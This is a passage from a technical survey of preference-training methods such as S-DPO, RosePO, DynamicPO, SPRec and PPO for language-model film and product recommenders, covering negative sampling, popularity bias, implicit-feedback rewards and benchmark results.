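| DPO | *Alien* | 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5) = 0.75 | 0.25 | *Alien* 0.25 |
| DPO | *Planet of the Apes* | 1.5/(1.5 + 1) = 0.60 | 0.40 | *Planet of the Apes* 0.40 |
| S-DPO | both | 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.50 | 0.50 | *Alien* 0.17, *Planet of the Apes* 0.33 |

S-DPO puts one third of the downward push on *Alien* and two thirds on *Planet of the Apes*. These weights depend on the ratio of each title's current probability to its probability after SFT, not on its current probability alone. At the first training step every ratio is 1, so a title with a probability of 0.4 gets the same weight as one with a probability of one in a million. Chen and colleagues are therefore only partly right when they argue that the weighting concentrates training on "hard" negatives, which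 the model is still likely to recommend.

For the same reason, a film can win its comparison without becoming the most likely recommendation. In the example, *Close Encounters* beats *Planet of the Apes* with probability 0.60, but the policy still recommends *Planet of the Apes* more often (0.50 versus 0.375).

Like SFT, S-DPO pushes down *Planet of the Apes*, even though the family would have liked it well enough. In this example, it pushes that film down twice as hard as *Alien*. If the family had given its full ranking, the full Plackett–Luce loss would include another factor for *Planet of the Apes* over *Alien*, here 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67, and training would widen the gap between them.

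### What the S-DPO experiments measured

Chen and colleagues' experiments involved no dialogue. They used the next-item test described earlier, in which the model receives only a user's past behaviour, here with books from Goodreads, musical artists from LastFM and films from MovieLens. Each list of 21 candidates held the right item and 20 random ones the user had not interacted with, so random guessing would succeed about 5% of the time. The simulated task included no stated wishes or refusals, and no second attempt after a bad suggestion.

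They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for up to five passes through the data, then ran up to three further passes of preference training with random negatives and β = 1. The table compares the resulting hit rates with those of TALLRec and LLaRA, the two SFT-based recommenders in the same test. LLaRA also uses signals from a conventional recommender.

| System | Goodreads | LastFM | MovieLens |
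|---|---|---|---|
| TALLRec | 0.498 | 0.418 | 0.390 |
| LLaRA | 0.529 | 0.451 | 0.474 |
| DPO, one negative | 0.638 | 0.634 | 0.495 |
| DPO, three negatives in separate pairs | 0.663 | 0.641 | 0.495 |
| S-DPO, three negatives | 0.666 | 0.648 | 0.526 |
| S-DPO, main result (three or five negatives) | 0.661 | 0.663 | 0.526 |

The gains from extra negatives are small for tests of this size. The MovieLens test used a tenth of the dataset's 943 users, so 0.495 and 0.526 correspond to 47 and 50 right answers out of about 95. On LastFM, the gap between DPO with one negative and S-DPO with three is less than two users out of about 122. The Goodreads gap, about 17 cases out of 600, is more convincing. S-DPO also takes less compute than separate pairs, since comparing one item with three negatives means scoring four titles instead of six.

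When Hu and colleagues later reran S-DPO on LastFM, the hit rate rose from 0.639 with one negative example to 0.675 with 19.

S-DPO has a much larger lead over TALLRec and LLaRA, but preference training probably explains only part of it. Chen and colleagues repeated the LastFM and MovieLens tests with other language models, and this time reported SFT on its own:

| Language model | Test | SFT | DPO, one negative | S-DPO, three | S-DPO, eight |
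|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | LastFM | 0.598 | 0.608 | 0.629 | 0.637 |
| Mistral 7B | LastFM | 0.783 | 0.742 | 0.768 | 0.782 |
| Pythia 2.8B | LastFM | 0.161 | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.220 |
| Llama 1 7B | MovieLens | 0.390 | 0.379 | 0.453 | 0.453 |
| Mistral 7B | MovieLens | 0.421 | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.495 |
| Pythia 2.8B | MovieLens | 0.105 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.147 |

On LastFM, the S-DPO paper's plain SFT of Llama 1 already scored far above TALLRec's 0.418, possibly because it computed the training loss only on item titles, unlike earlier systems. S-DPO then added about four points. With Mistral, the strongest model on LastFM, S-DPO brought no improvement over SFT, and DPO with one negative did worse than SFT. The Mistral result contradicts the paper's claim that S-DPO "consistently outperformed" the ordinary language-modelling loss.

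### Beta and titles that do not exist

β determines how far the policy must move to satisfy a comparison. For DPO to give the recorded choice a probability of 0.9 at β = 1, the chosen title's ratio must be nine times the rejected title's. At β = 0.1 it must be 9¹⁰ times as large, or about 3.5 billion. Most of that has to come from pushing the rejected title down, because a title that starts at 0.25 can become at most four times as likely.

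The loss contains only the titles in the comparison, so it does not control where the rejected title's probability goes. Some may go to other good films, and some to strings of tokens that name no film. The loss can also improve while the chosen title becomes less likely, as long as the rejected title's probability falls faster. S-DPO appears to reduce this last risk. In Chen and colleagues' LastFM runs, the implicit reward of the preferred items rose more steadily with S-DPO than with DPO.

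They also tried values of β from 0.1 to 5 on LastFM. When β was too small, the model gave fewer valid answers and fewer correct ones. They attribute this to preference training overriding what the model learned in SFT, which would include how to answer with a real title. When β was too large, the model stayed so close to the reference model that it learned little about ranking.

The best value of β varies widely between tasks. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. In *Mult-DPO*, Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026) settled on 0.005 for Goodreads but needed a larger value for film requests on Reddit. They suggest that a language model starts out better at conversations, where it can use what people write, so more of its initial ability is worth preserving. Such a small β may also have been safe on Goodreads because their system ranked existing titles instead of writing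 new ones.

*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restricts generation to the catalogue, as *MSL* does, so the model cannot invent titles. At each step, it blocks every token that cannot continue a title in the catalogue.

Many newer systems replace titles with short codes of a few tokens each, but random sampling can still produce a code that matches no item, as *xGR* (2025) notes. *MiniOneRec* (2025) therefore restricts its search to valid outputs during reinforcement learning, and *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) describes such restrictions as typical.

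*Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) combines this restriction with a penalty like the one in RLHF. The model searches a tree of allowed three-token codes and proposes 32 of them for each query. A second language model scores the matching products, and training penalises the first model for moving away from its fixed starting point.

A restriction of this kind guarantees that the item exists, but it can hide damage done by training. If training has moved most of the probability onto nonsense, the system will still return a real title, chosen according to the probability left on real titles. The share of valid answers will be 100% even if the ranking has become worse.

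### After S-DPO

S-DPO became a standard baseline, and much later work changed how it treats negatives. *RosePO* (Liao, Wu et al., 2024) chose negatives deliberately and weakened the training signal where a smaller recommender predicted that the user might prefer the "rejected" item. Ding et al. and Hu et al. proposed further variants.

Tan and Chen, who had both worked on S-DPO, later criticised the approach more broadly. They and their co-authors argued that random negatives are often too easy, and that a model can widen the gap in implicit reward while its recommendations get worse. They instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own candidates and the one that matches the user's next item receives a reward of 1. The others receive 0, minus a penalty that is larger for wrong items to which the model gave a higher probability. Tan and colleagues report that this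 method beat S-DPO on all three of their datasets.

Zhu and colleagues addressed a different limitation, which is that S-DPO allows only one chosen item. When someone asks Reddit for a film, several of the answers may be good. The Plackett–Luce probability that all the good answers outrank all the negatives is a sum over every possible order of the good ones, which for ten films means 3.6 million orders. Mult-DPO replaces the sum with a simpler formula that compares each good answer with the full set of candidates:

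L = −sum over the good answers of log[ρ(good answer)^β / (sum of ρ(y)^β over all candidates)]

The formula leaves out a constant that does not affect training. With one good answer, the formula is the same as S-DPO. In general, it understates the exact probability. If the family accepts both *Close Encounters* and *Planet of the Apes* and rejects *Alien*, the formula gives 0.33 with the ratios from the worked example, while the exact value is 0.58. With the constant restored, the simpler formula's loss is never lower than the exact loss, so training on it is still safe in that respect.

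Their experiments are more relevant to conversational recommenders than those of Chen and colleagues, because one of the three datasets consists of Reddit conversations and the system had to rank the whole catalogue. These are the NDCG@5 scores for Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters:

| Training | Goodreads | MovieLens | Reddit conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.063 |
| SFT (BigRec) | 0.111 | 0.075 | 0.123 |
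| DPO | 0.087 | 0.056 | 0.092 |
| S-DPO | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| All good–bad pairs (LiPO) | 0.125 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Mult-DPO | 0.129 | 0.075 | 0.137 |

Zhu and colleagues report standard errors of 0.002 to 0.0035. On the Reddit conversations, DPO and S-DPO both did clearly worse than the SFT system, even though preference training started from an SFT model and Zhu and colleagues tuned β separately for each method. S-DPO beat SFT in the 21-candidate test, but not in conversations with a full catalogue.

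Ignoring the other good answers may be part of the reason, but it can't be the whole reason, because LiPO compares every good answer with every negative and also finished below SFT. Mult-DPO did better than SFT on the conversations, so preference training can help there, although this is one result from the group that designed the method.

Zhu and colleagues also extended the loss to several grades of preference, so that a model could learn that the family loves *Close Encounters*, would accept *Planet of the Apes* and refuses *Alien*. They tested this version on MovieLens, where users give star ratings. A model with half a billion parameters reached an NDCG@5 of 0.073, up from 0.065 when every film was treated as either good or bad. They did not test it on the Reddit conversations.

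## Which items should count as rejected?

Every loss in the DPO family needs a rejected item to make less likely, but user data mostly records what people chose. Even in the INSPIRED dataset, where seekers could refuse the final suggestion, hardly any did. Developers therefore treat items the user did not choose as rejected, though the user would have enjoyed some of them.

### How a false negative does harm

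A false negative is an item that training treats as rejected although the user would have liked it. Suppose the family chose *Planet of the Apes*, but the fine-tuned model gave a slightly higher score to *Close Encounters*, which they would love. The table shows one DPO step from there, once with each possible negative. As before, the figures are invented, β is 1 and a step of size 1 acts directly on the scores.

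| Film | The family | Before | After, with *Alien* as negative | After, with *Close Encounters* as negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Close Encounters* | would love it | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| *Planet of the Apes* | chose it | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| *Alien* | would refuse it | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

With *Close Encounters* as the negative, the film the family would like best loses two fifths of its probability, while the probability of *Alien* hardly changes. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 in both cases, so a developer couldn't tell them apart by watching the loss. A language model that learns to avoid *Close Encounters* here may also avoid it in similar conversations with other families.

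### Random negatives and hard ones

The simplest policy is to draw negatives, the items counted as rejected, at random. In a catalogue of thousands of films, a random draw is rarely one the user wants, but training on it changes the model little, because the model already gives most of the catalogue a low probability. Hard negatives, which the model rates highly, correct it where it is most likely to go wrong, but the items a good recommender rates highly are also the ones most likely to please the user. As the model improves, more of its apparent mistakes will be false negatives, items counted as rejected that the user would have liked.

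Document search has the same problem. According to the survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), random negatives give a weak signal, and searching for hard ones often turns up relevant documents that nobody had labelled.

In *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise between random negatives and the hardest one, drawing the negative at random from the model's current top 50. Their recommender, which is not a language model, predicts a shopper's next Amazon purchase from product codes, pictures and descriptions. On toys and games, NDCG@5 was 0.0491 with random negatives, 0.0497 when the negative was always the highest-scoring wrong item, and 0.0521 with the compromise. They think always using the highest-scoring wrong item did worse than the compromise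 because of false negatives. That is plausible, but a lack of variety among the negatives could also explain these scores.

Liao and colleagues compared several kinds of rejected item using Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. For "helpfulness", their method, RosePO, drew the rejected item from the candidates that the fine-tuned model had rated above the correct one. If there were none, it drew the item at random. For "harmlessness", they tried rejecting either the item whose text most resembled the user's history, to discourage recommendations based on surface similarity, or an item drawn with probability proportional to its popularity.

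The test asked for the right item from a short list with 20 random alternatives. These are hit rates for the first choice, averaged over five runs:

| Training | Negatives | MovieLens | Goodreads | Steam (games) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | none | 0.467 | 0.517 | 0.511 |
| RosePO | random | 0.463 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| RosePO | similar to history | 0.440 | 0.531 | 0.512 |
| RosePO | popular | 0.476 | 0.533 | 0.526 |
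| RosePO | model's own mistakes | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.532 |
| DPO | model's own mistakes | 0.448 | 0.509 | 0.467 |
| DPO plus an SFT term | model's own mistakes | 0.501 | 0.534 | 0.529 |

The model's own mistakes were the best negatives on all three datasets, though they beat random ones by only about four users on MovieLens and half a percentage point on Steam. More strikingly, plain DPO did worse than SFT everywhere. Hard negatives helped only when another part of the loss limited the damage.

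### Allowing for doubt

In RosePO, that something is an estimate of how doubtful each pair is. SASRec, the small conventional recommender, scores the chosen item s₁ and the rejected item s₂. The method turns these into a probability that the label is the wrong way round:

ε = exp(s₂) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)]

If m is the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected items, the loss is

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

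Ordinary DPO is the case ε = 0, where a wider gap always lowers the loss. When ε is above 0, the loss is lowest at σ(m) = 1 − ε, and widening the gap further raises it. Liao and colleagues give the example of a fan of romantic films who chose *The Bridges of Madison County*, for whom *Before Sunrise* is a doubtful negative and *Toy Story* a fairly safe one. If SASRec scored *Before Sunrise* one point below the chosen film, ε would be 0.27, and the training target would be a 73% probability that the chosen film is preferred. If *Toy Story* scored four points below, the target would be 98%.

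The loss is at its minimum when m equals s₁ − s₂, so the model learns to reproduce SASRec's gap between the two items. If SASRec scores the "rejected" item higher, the model learns to rank it higher too. The user's recorded choice helped to train SASRec and determines which items the loss compares, but it no longer determines which one the model learns to rank higher. RosePO can therefore identify a false negative only when SASRec does, and SASRec alone found the right item 41% of the time on Goodreads and 39% on Steam, well below the fine-tuned language model.

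Estimating doubt may not account for most of RosePO's improvement, either. Plain DPO with an added SFT term, which doesn't estimate doubt, came within a percentage point of RosePO on every dataset.

Ding and colleagues also use SASRec in Negative-aware Preference Optimization (NAPO), but for two purposes. The first is to obtain more negatives with little extra computation. NAPO reuses scores that the language model has already calculated for other users in the same training batch, provided their histories are similar according to SASRec. This increases the number of negatives per user from three random ones to 33. The reused scores are approximate because the model calculated them from other users' histories.

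The second purpose is to set a margin by which the chosen item must win. The margin grows when SASRec is confident that the user would not want the negatives, and shrinks when it is less sure. In a 21-candidate test with Llama 2, NAPO picked the right item more often than S-DPO with three negatives:

| Method | Goodreads | LastFM | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-DPO | 0.666 | 0.648 | 0.670 |
| NAPO | 0.746 | 0.696 | 0.822 |
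| NAPO without borrowed negatives | 0.673 | 0.655 | – |
| NAPO with a fixed margin | 0.724 | 0.680 | – |

Most of the gain came from the borrowed negatives. Adding them to S-DPO without the changing margin raised its score to 0.741 on Goodreads and 0.686 on LastFM. The changing margin added about two points. It cannot protect a particular film, because NAPO bases the margin on SASRec's average confidence over the whole batch. If one family's batch contains *Close Encounters* among dozens of safe negatives, the margin will hardly change.

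Other methods act on individual items or even tokens. *Improving LLM-based Recommendation with Self-Hard Negatives from Intermediate Layers* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes hard negatives from the language model's middle layers, which make cruder predictions than its final layer. Training penalises the wrong tokens those layers favour, and a small conventional recommender reduces the penalty where a token may lead to an item the user would like. *Dual-Tree LLM-Enhanced Negative Sampling for Implicit Collaborative Filtering* (2026), which trains conventional recommenders, goes further by using a language model to identify likely false negatives and then treating them as positives.

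Giving plausible alternatives partial credit made Tan and colleagues' reinforcement-learning system less accurate. They rewarded items either for resembling the recorded item in meaning or for scoring well with SASRec. On Amazon's industrial and scientific products, these rewards gave an NDCG@10 of 0.039 and 0.041, respectively, against 0.122 when only the recorded item earned a reward. Both substitute rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, so the model was earning more partial credit without getting better at predicting the purchase.

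However, that test, like every comparison of negatives here, counts only the recorded item as correct, so a method that stopped suppressing *Close Encounters* would get no credit for recommending it.

### When more negatives stop helping

Chen and colleagues tested S-DPO on LastFM with 1, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15 random negatives, and accuracy kept improving as the number increased. Hu and colleagues found that too many negatives hurt DMPO, another extension of DPO to several negatives. Its hit rate on the same dataset rose from 0.622 with one negative to 0.633 with three, then fell to 0.585 with 15, even though the training loss kept falling.

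The two losses combine negatives differently. S-DPO compares the chosen item with the sum of the negatives' probability ratios, whereas DMPO compares it with their average implicit reward:

L = −log σ(implicit reward of the chosen item − average implicit reward of the negatives)

Suppose there are 15 negatives, of which 14 are easy and one is hard. Training has cut the probability of each easy one to a tenth of its value after SFT, but has left the chosen item and the hard negative where they were. With β = 1:

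| Loss | Estimated chance that the chosen item wins | Loss value | Hard negative's share of the downward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMPO | 0.90 | 0.11 | 7% |
| S-DPO | 0.29 | 1.22 | 42% |

DMPO's loss is now close to its minimum, although the model is no better at separating the two items that were hard to separate. Hu and colleagues call this gradient suppression. SFT has already made most random negatives improbable, and DMPO gives each of them the same weight as a hard one, so training mostly lowers the probability of items that were already improbable. In one of their DMPO runs, the share of negatives that the model rated at least as likely as the chosen item rose from 6.3% to 7.6% as the loss fell.

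Hu and colleagues suggest that S-DPO kept improving in their own tests because it gives a negative less weight once that negative's probability has fallen. A third loss, MPPO, peaked at 0.692 with five negatives and fell to 0.665 with 19. So the two papers don't really contradict each other, because extra negatives are safe if the loss can give the easy ones little or no weight.

Their remedy, DynamicPO, has two parts:

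- At each step it keeps only the negatives near the boundary. If the model rates any negatives above the chosen item, it uses only those. Otherwise it sorts the negatives into three clusters by probability and uses the top cluster. On average this kept 3.4 negatives per example.
- It also sets a separate β for each negative it keeps. A hard negative gets a smaller β, so the model can move further to correct the order.

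With 15 negatives, DynamicPO raised DMPO's hit rate from 0.585 to 0.666 on LastFM, from 0.535 to 0.673 on Goodreads and from 0.638 to 0.699 on Steam. Nearly all of the gain came from how it selects negatives. On LastFM, the hit rate was still 0.659 without the changing β but fell to 0.588 without the selection. Just keeping the three most probable negatives gave 0.649. Adding DynamicPO to S-DPO raised the LastFM hit rate by half a percentage point, a difference of less than one user.

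DynamicPO does not account for false negatives. It concentrates training on the unchosen items that the model rates highest, where false negatives are most likely. The higher scores suggest that the benefit outweighed the harm in these tests, but the training negatives came from a random sample. If a developer took them from the highest-rated items in the whole catalogue, the harm could outweigh the benefit.

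### Why recommendations bunch together

The choice of negatives also affects how varied the recommendations are. Suppose the system knows nothing about its users, and half of them choose *Close Encounters*, 30% *Planet of the Apes* and 20% *Alien*. A model trained perfectly with SFT will learn those probabilities. If the system returns the most probable title, it will recommend *Close Encounters* to everyone.

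Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPRec*, argue that DPO makes this worse. Let p(y) be how often film y appears as the chosen item and q(y) how often training draws it as a negative. Training will see film a beat film b in proportion to p(a)q(b), and b beat a in proportion to p(b)q(a). The Bradley–Terry reward that fits these results is log[p(y)/q(y)]. Putting that into the formula for the best policy gives their theorem:

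π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × [p(y | x)/q(y | x)]^(1/β)

Random negatives make q the same for every film, so nothing offsets the popularity in p:

| Film | Share of choices, and probability after SFT | DPO, random negatives, β = 1 | DPO, random negatives, β = 0.1 | DPO, negatives drawn from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Close Encounters* | 0.50 | 0.66 | over 0.99 | 0.50 |
| *Planet of the Apes* | 0.30 | 0.24 | under 0.01 | 0.30 |
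| *Alien* | 0.20 | 0.11 | under 0.01 | 0.20 |

If the negatives come from the model itself, q matches p once the model has learned the data, and DPO does not push the distribution to become sharper. But self-generated negatives do not make the recommendations less popular than the users' own choices. Liao and colleagues drew negatives by popularity, which counteracts p more directly. Their combined version of RosePO, which mixed all three kinds of negative, reduced popularity bias on every dataset and was still more accurate than SFT.

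Gao and colleagues tested the prediction with 100 items in five popularity groups and a model given no user history. The model recommended items from the most popular group slightly more often than the others after SFT, and almost exclusively after DPO with random negatives.

The experiment is close to a worst case. When the model has a user's history, p(y | x) is the chance that this user will choose y, so sharpening it can favour the user's own tastes over items that are popular overall. Whether DPO narrows recommendations in practice therefore depends on how well the model distinguishes between users.

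### What SPRec gains and gives up

SPRec uses the model's own recommendations as negatives. In each round, the current model recommends one item for every training example, and that item becomes the rejected one. SPRec then runs an SFT step on the recorded choices and a DPO step on the new pairs. An item that the model recommends too often will often appear as a negative, so DPO will make the model less likely to recommend it.

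Gao and colleagues measured narrowing by the number of distinct titles as a share of all recommendations, the share that went to the three most recommended titles, and how the mix of categories compared with users' histories. After SFT, the model recommended only 142 different books across 1,000 Goodreads test cases, and SPRec raised this to 209. The table shows how concentrated the recommendations were, along with accuracy over the full catalogue. The random negatives column reports a variant that keeps SPRec's alternating steps and changes only the source of the negatives.

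| Dataset | Measure | SFT | S-DPO | SPRec, random negatives | SPRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | Share of top three titles | 0.256 | 0.245 | 0.222 | 0.151 |
| | NDCG@5 | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| Goodreads | Share of top three titles | 0.317 | 0.327 | 0.338 | 0.217 |
| | NDCG@5 | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| CDs and vinyl | Share of top three titles | 0.260 | 0.212 | 0.254 | 0.167 |
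| | NDCG@5 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Steam | Share of top three titles | 0.391 | 0.351 | 0.253 | 0.256 |
| | NDCG@5 | 0.077 | 0.081 | 0.084 | 0.089 |

Compared with SFT, SPRec cut the share of the top three titles by roughly a third or more and was more accurate on all four datasets. But the table gives little support to the general claim that DPO amplifies popularity, because S-DPO concentrated recommendations more than SFT did only on Goodreads, and only slightly. Ding and colleagues compared the popularity of each recommendation with that of the user's past items and found that S-DPO had less popularity bias than SFT.

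The drop in accuracy that accompanies SPRec's variety is clearest on Goodreads, where its top five contained the right book for 33 of 1,000 test cases, against 42 for both S-DPO and the version with random negatives. On MovieLens, SPRec beat the version with random negatives by a similar amount, and with so few hits either difference could be chance. SPRec treats the model's recommendation as rejected without checking whether the user might have liked it, so some of the added variety may come from suppressing good suggestions.

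The SFT step limits this. Without it, the top three titles made up only 8% of MovieLens recommendations, but NDCG@5 fell to 0.015, less than half of SPRec's score.

Tan and colleagues later ran SPRec on three other datasets, where its NDCG@10 was 4 to 6% higher than S-DPO's. But D³, which changes only how the fine-tuned model generates titles, scored slightly higher than SPRec on two of the three. SPRec's negatives are slightly out of date by the time DPO begins, unlike those in Tan and colleagues' own system. When started from an SFT model, that system scored higher than SPRec on toys and Yelp businesses but slightly lower on industrial products (0.111 against 0.114).

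## Can behaviour stand in for stated preferences?

The methods described so far learn from recorded choices, such as a purchase, a star rating or the film a crowdworker named. People chatting with a recommender rarely leave such definite evidence of their preferences. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But every user leaves implicit feedback, such as clicks, pauses or a change of tone, and developers have tried to turn it into a reward.

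### From a pause to a number

Suppose the recommender suggests *Alien* and the parents take 40 seconds to answer. The system logs the pause, a program converts it into a score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The logs cover only replies that a user has seen, so developers usually train a reward model on the logs to score the new replies the recommender writes during training.

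A forty-second pause could mean that the parents are reading about the film with interest, that the reply confused them, or that someone came to the door. The other signals are just as ambiguous.

A click shows that a title or picture attracted someone, but not that they would enjoy the film. Users can also click only on what the system shows them. Suppose it has shown *Alien* 100 times and got 20 clicks, has shown *Close Encounters* five times and got three, and has never shown *Planet of the Apes*. *Alien* has the most clicks, *Close Encounters* has a higher click rate based on very little evidence, and *Planet of the Apes* has no click rate at all. If a model trained on these logs then decides what to show next, the system may never show *Planet of the Apes* or collect any data on it. Chatbot users also seldom follow links, according to Chang and colleagues, and it is unclear what it means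 when they do.

Chang and colleagues studied how much reading behaviour reveals about preferences. They had 59 crowdworkers question language models about topics from Wikipedia, recorded each worker's mouse movements, and used a webcam to estimate where the worker was looking. In 695 cases the worker compared two replies side by side. Reward models that used only the text predicted the worker's preference about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A model that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers selected the most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on.

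Behaviour carries information about preferences, but this predictor was wrong in more than a third of cases. Part of what it measured had nothing to do with preference. Workers read the left-hand reply faster than the right-hand one, and on long replies the mouse followed their eyes because they had to scroll. Reading styles also varied widely, with some workers reading steadily to the end, some repeatedly going back, and some barely reading the reply at all.

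A sentiment classifier can easily misread tone. It may score "that film gave me nightmares for weeks" as negative, though from a horror fan it is praise, or score a polite refusal as positive.

A long conversation may mean that the user is enjoying the search or that the early suggestions were bad. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) found that average ratings of a health-coaching chatbot fell from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 from the fifteenth turn on. Replies that took less than ten seconds averaged 4.25, and those that took over 30 seconds averaged 3.98, so even explicit ratings may partly reflect the system's speed. These are correlations, and slow replies may have answered harder questions.

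### Three signals in one reward

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback*, applied this approach to a conversational recommender. Their reward model learns from three signals:

- Engagement is the time a user spends on a reply or item, or how far they scroll.
- Sentiment change is the difference in the user's tone before and after the recommendation, as scored by a classifier.
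- Coherence is the similarity between the vector for the user's request and the vector for the recommended item.

Coherence is not really user feedback, because a program can calculate it before the user has reacted.

A reward based on behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose parents react well to *Planet of the Apes* but spend longer on *Alien*, only because they are checking how frightening it is. A reward that gives too much weight to time spent could favour *Alien*.

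| Film | Engagement | Sentiment change | Coherence | Total, equal weights | Total, engagement counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Planet of the Apes* | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| *Alien* | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Training would favour *Planet of the Apes* if the weights were equal, but the film that worried the parents if engagement had a heavier weight.

### How PPO uses the reward

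Yang and colleagues trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In each round of training a conversational recommender, the policy produces a batch of conversations, the reward model scores its replies, and PPO makes several passes over the batch, adjusting the policy. The updated policy then produces the next batch.

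For each reply a in conversation state s, PPO estimates an advantage A, which is how much better things went than expected. A value function V supplies the expectation by predicting the total reward still to come. For a conversation that runs to its end, a simple version is

A = reward now + discounted later rewards − V(s)

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. If V(s) is 1.0 and the rewards come to 1.7, the advantage is 0.7, and training should make the reply more likely.

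The repeated passes create a risk. The batch came from the old policy, so it becomes a poorer guide as the policy changes. PPO therefore tracks the ratio

w = π(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

where π_old is the policy that produced the batch, and maximises the average of

min(w × A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the allowed range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2:

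| Advantage | Ratio w | w × A | Clipped version | Lower value, used in training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | keeps raising the reply's probability |
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | no incentive to raise it further |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | no incentive to lower it further |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | lowers it at full strength |

PPO takes the lower value so that the clip does not weaken the correction when a bad reply has become more likely, as the last row shows.

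Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2. The best version with a penalty on divergence from the old policy averaged 0.74, and a version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39.

Clipping limits how much the policy changes in each round, but it can still move far over many rounds. RLHF for language models therefore usually also penalizes the policy for moving away from the frozen reference model. The objective Yang and colleagues give includes clipping but not this penalty.

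### What the ReDial experiment found

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on dialogues from ReDial and OpenDialKG. They then trained it with PPO on batches of 128 conversations with a simulated user that followed behavioural rules of thumb. These are the ReDial results, with hit rate and NDCG as percentages. BLEU-4 measures how closely the wording matches the recorded reply.

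| Training | Hit@5 | NDCG@5 | BLEU-4 | Change in satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 42.3 | 34.1 | 21.5 | – |
| PPO, coherence only | 44.5 | 34.3 | 22.9 | +8.1% |
| PPO, sentiment change only | 46.9 | 36.8 | 23.5 | +9.2% |
| PPO, engagement only | 48.2 | 38.6 | 24.1 | +10.4% |
| PPO, all three | 56.0 | 47.8 | 26.3 | +17.1% |

The full reward raised the hit rate on OpenDialKG from 38.6 to 53.4. Yang and colleagues ran each experiment three times and report standard deviations of 1.2% or less, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the improvement.

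Used separately, the three signals raised hit rate by 2.2, 4.6 and 5.9 points. These gains add up to 12.7 points, close to the 13.7 they gained together, which suggests that each signal contributes something different. On NDCG, the separate gains add up to only 7.4 points, but the combined reward again gained 13.7. The paper does not explain why combining the signals helped the ranking so much more.

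Engagement was the most useful signal, but Yang and colleagues had to emulate it because ReDial doesn't record how long the seeker looked at a reply. An emulated signal contains only the information its rules put there, and the paper doesn't give those rules. If the rules assigned higher engagement to films resembling the recorded one, the reward indirectly gave the model the answer. Otherwise, it is hard to see how the signal taught the model which film a crowdworker had named.

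The satisfaction score isn't independent of the reward either. It is a weighted average of the gains in engagement and sentiment, and the full reward included both, so its 17.1% rise mostly confirms that PPO increased what it was trained to increase. The coherence-only model is a partial exception, because its satisfaction score rose by 8.1% although training rewarded neither engagement nor sentiment. But no real user rated any of the conversations, and the emulated user may simply have been more engaged by relevant items.

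The model is also small and old. A current language model starts with far more knowledge of films and better conversational skills, so the same training might help it less. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that results from simulated feedback do not carry over directly to real use.

### Why the hit rates look so high

*User Simulator-Guided Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Reasoning LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (Xiang, Pan and Wei, 2026) reports a Recall@10 of 0.270 on ReDial for a new system called SMTPO, whose recommender has 8 billion parameters. If the two tests were the same, this recommender would find the target twice as often as a model more than 20 times its size, with half as many guesses.

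Other results on the dataset make this implausible. When Kostric and Balog reran PECRS, a recommender built on the same size of GPT-2, its first 50 recommendations included the target 38.3% of the time. The SFT baseline in the PPO experiment already had a hit rate of 42.3% with only five recommendations.

In *Retrieval, Scoring, and Decoding Shape Performance and Stability in LLM-based Conversational Recommendation*, Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues (2026) show how much the evaluation protocol can change a score. They tested each dialogue once. The targets were all the recommendations the seeker had accepted, and a system scored a hit if it found any one of them. They then ran Claude Opus 4.6 with and without a list of candidates.

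| System | Films it could choose from | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PECRS (GPT-2) | about 95% of ReDial's films | Recall@10 | 0.189 |
| PECRS (GPT-2) | about 95% of ReDial's films | Recall@50 | 0.383 |
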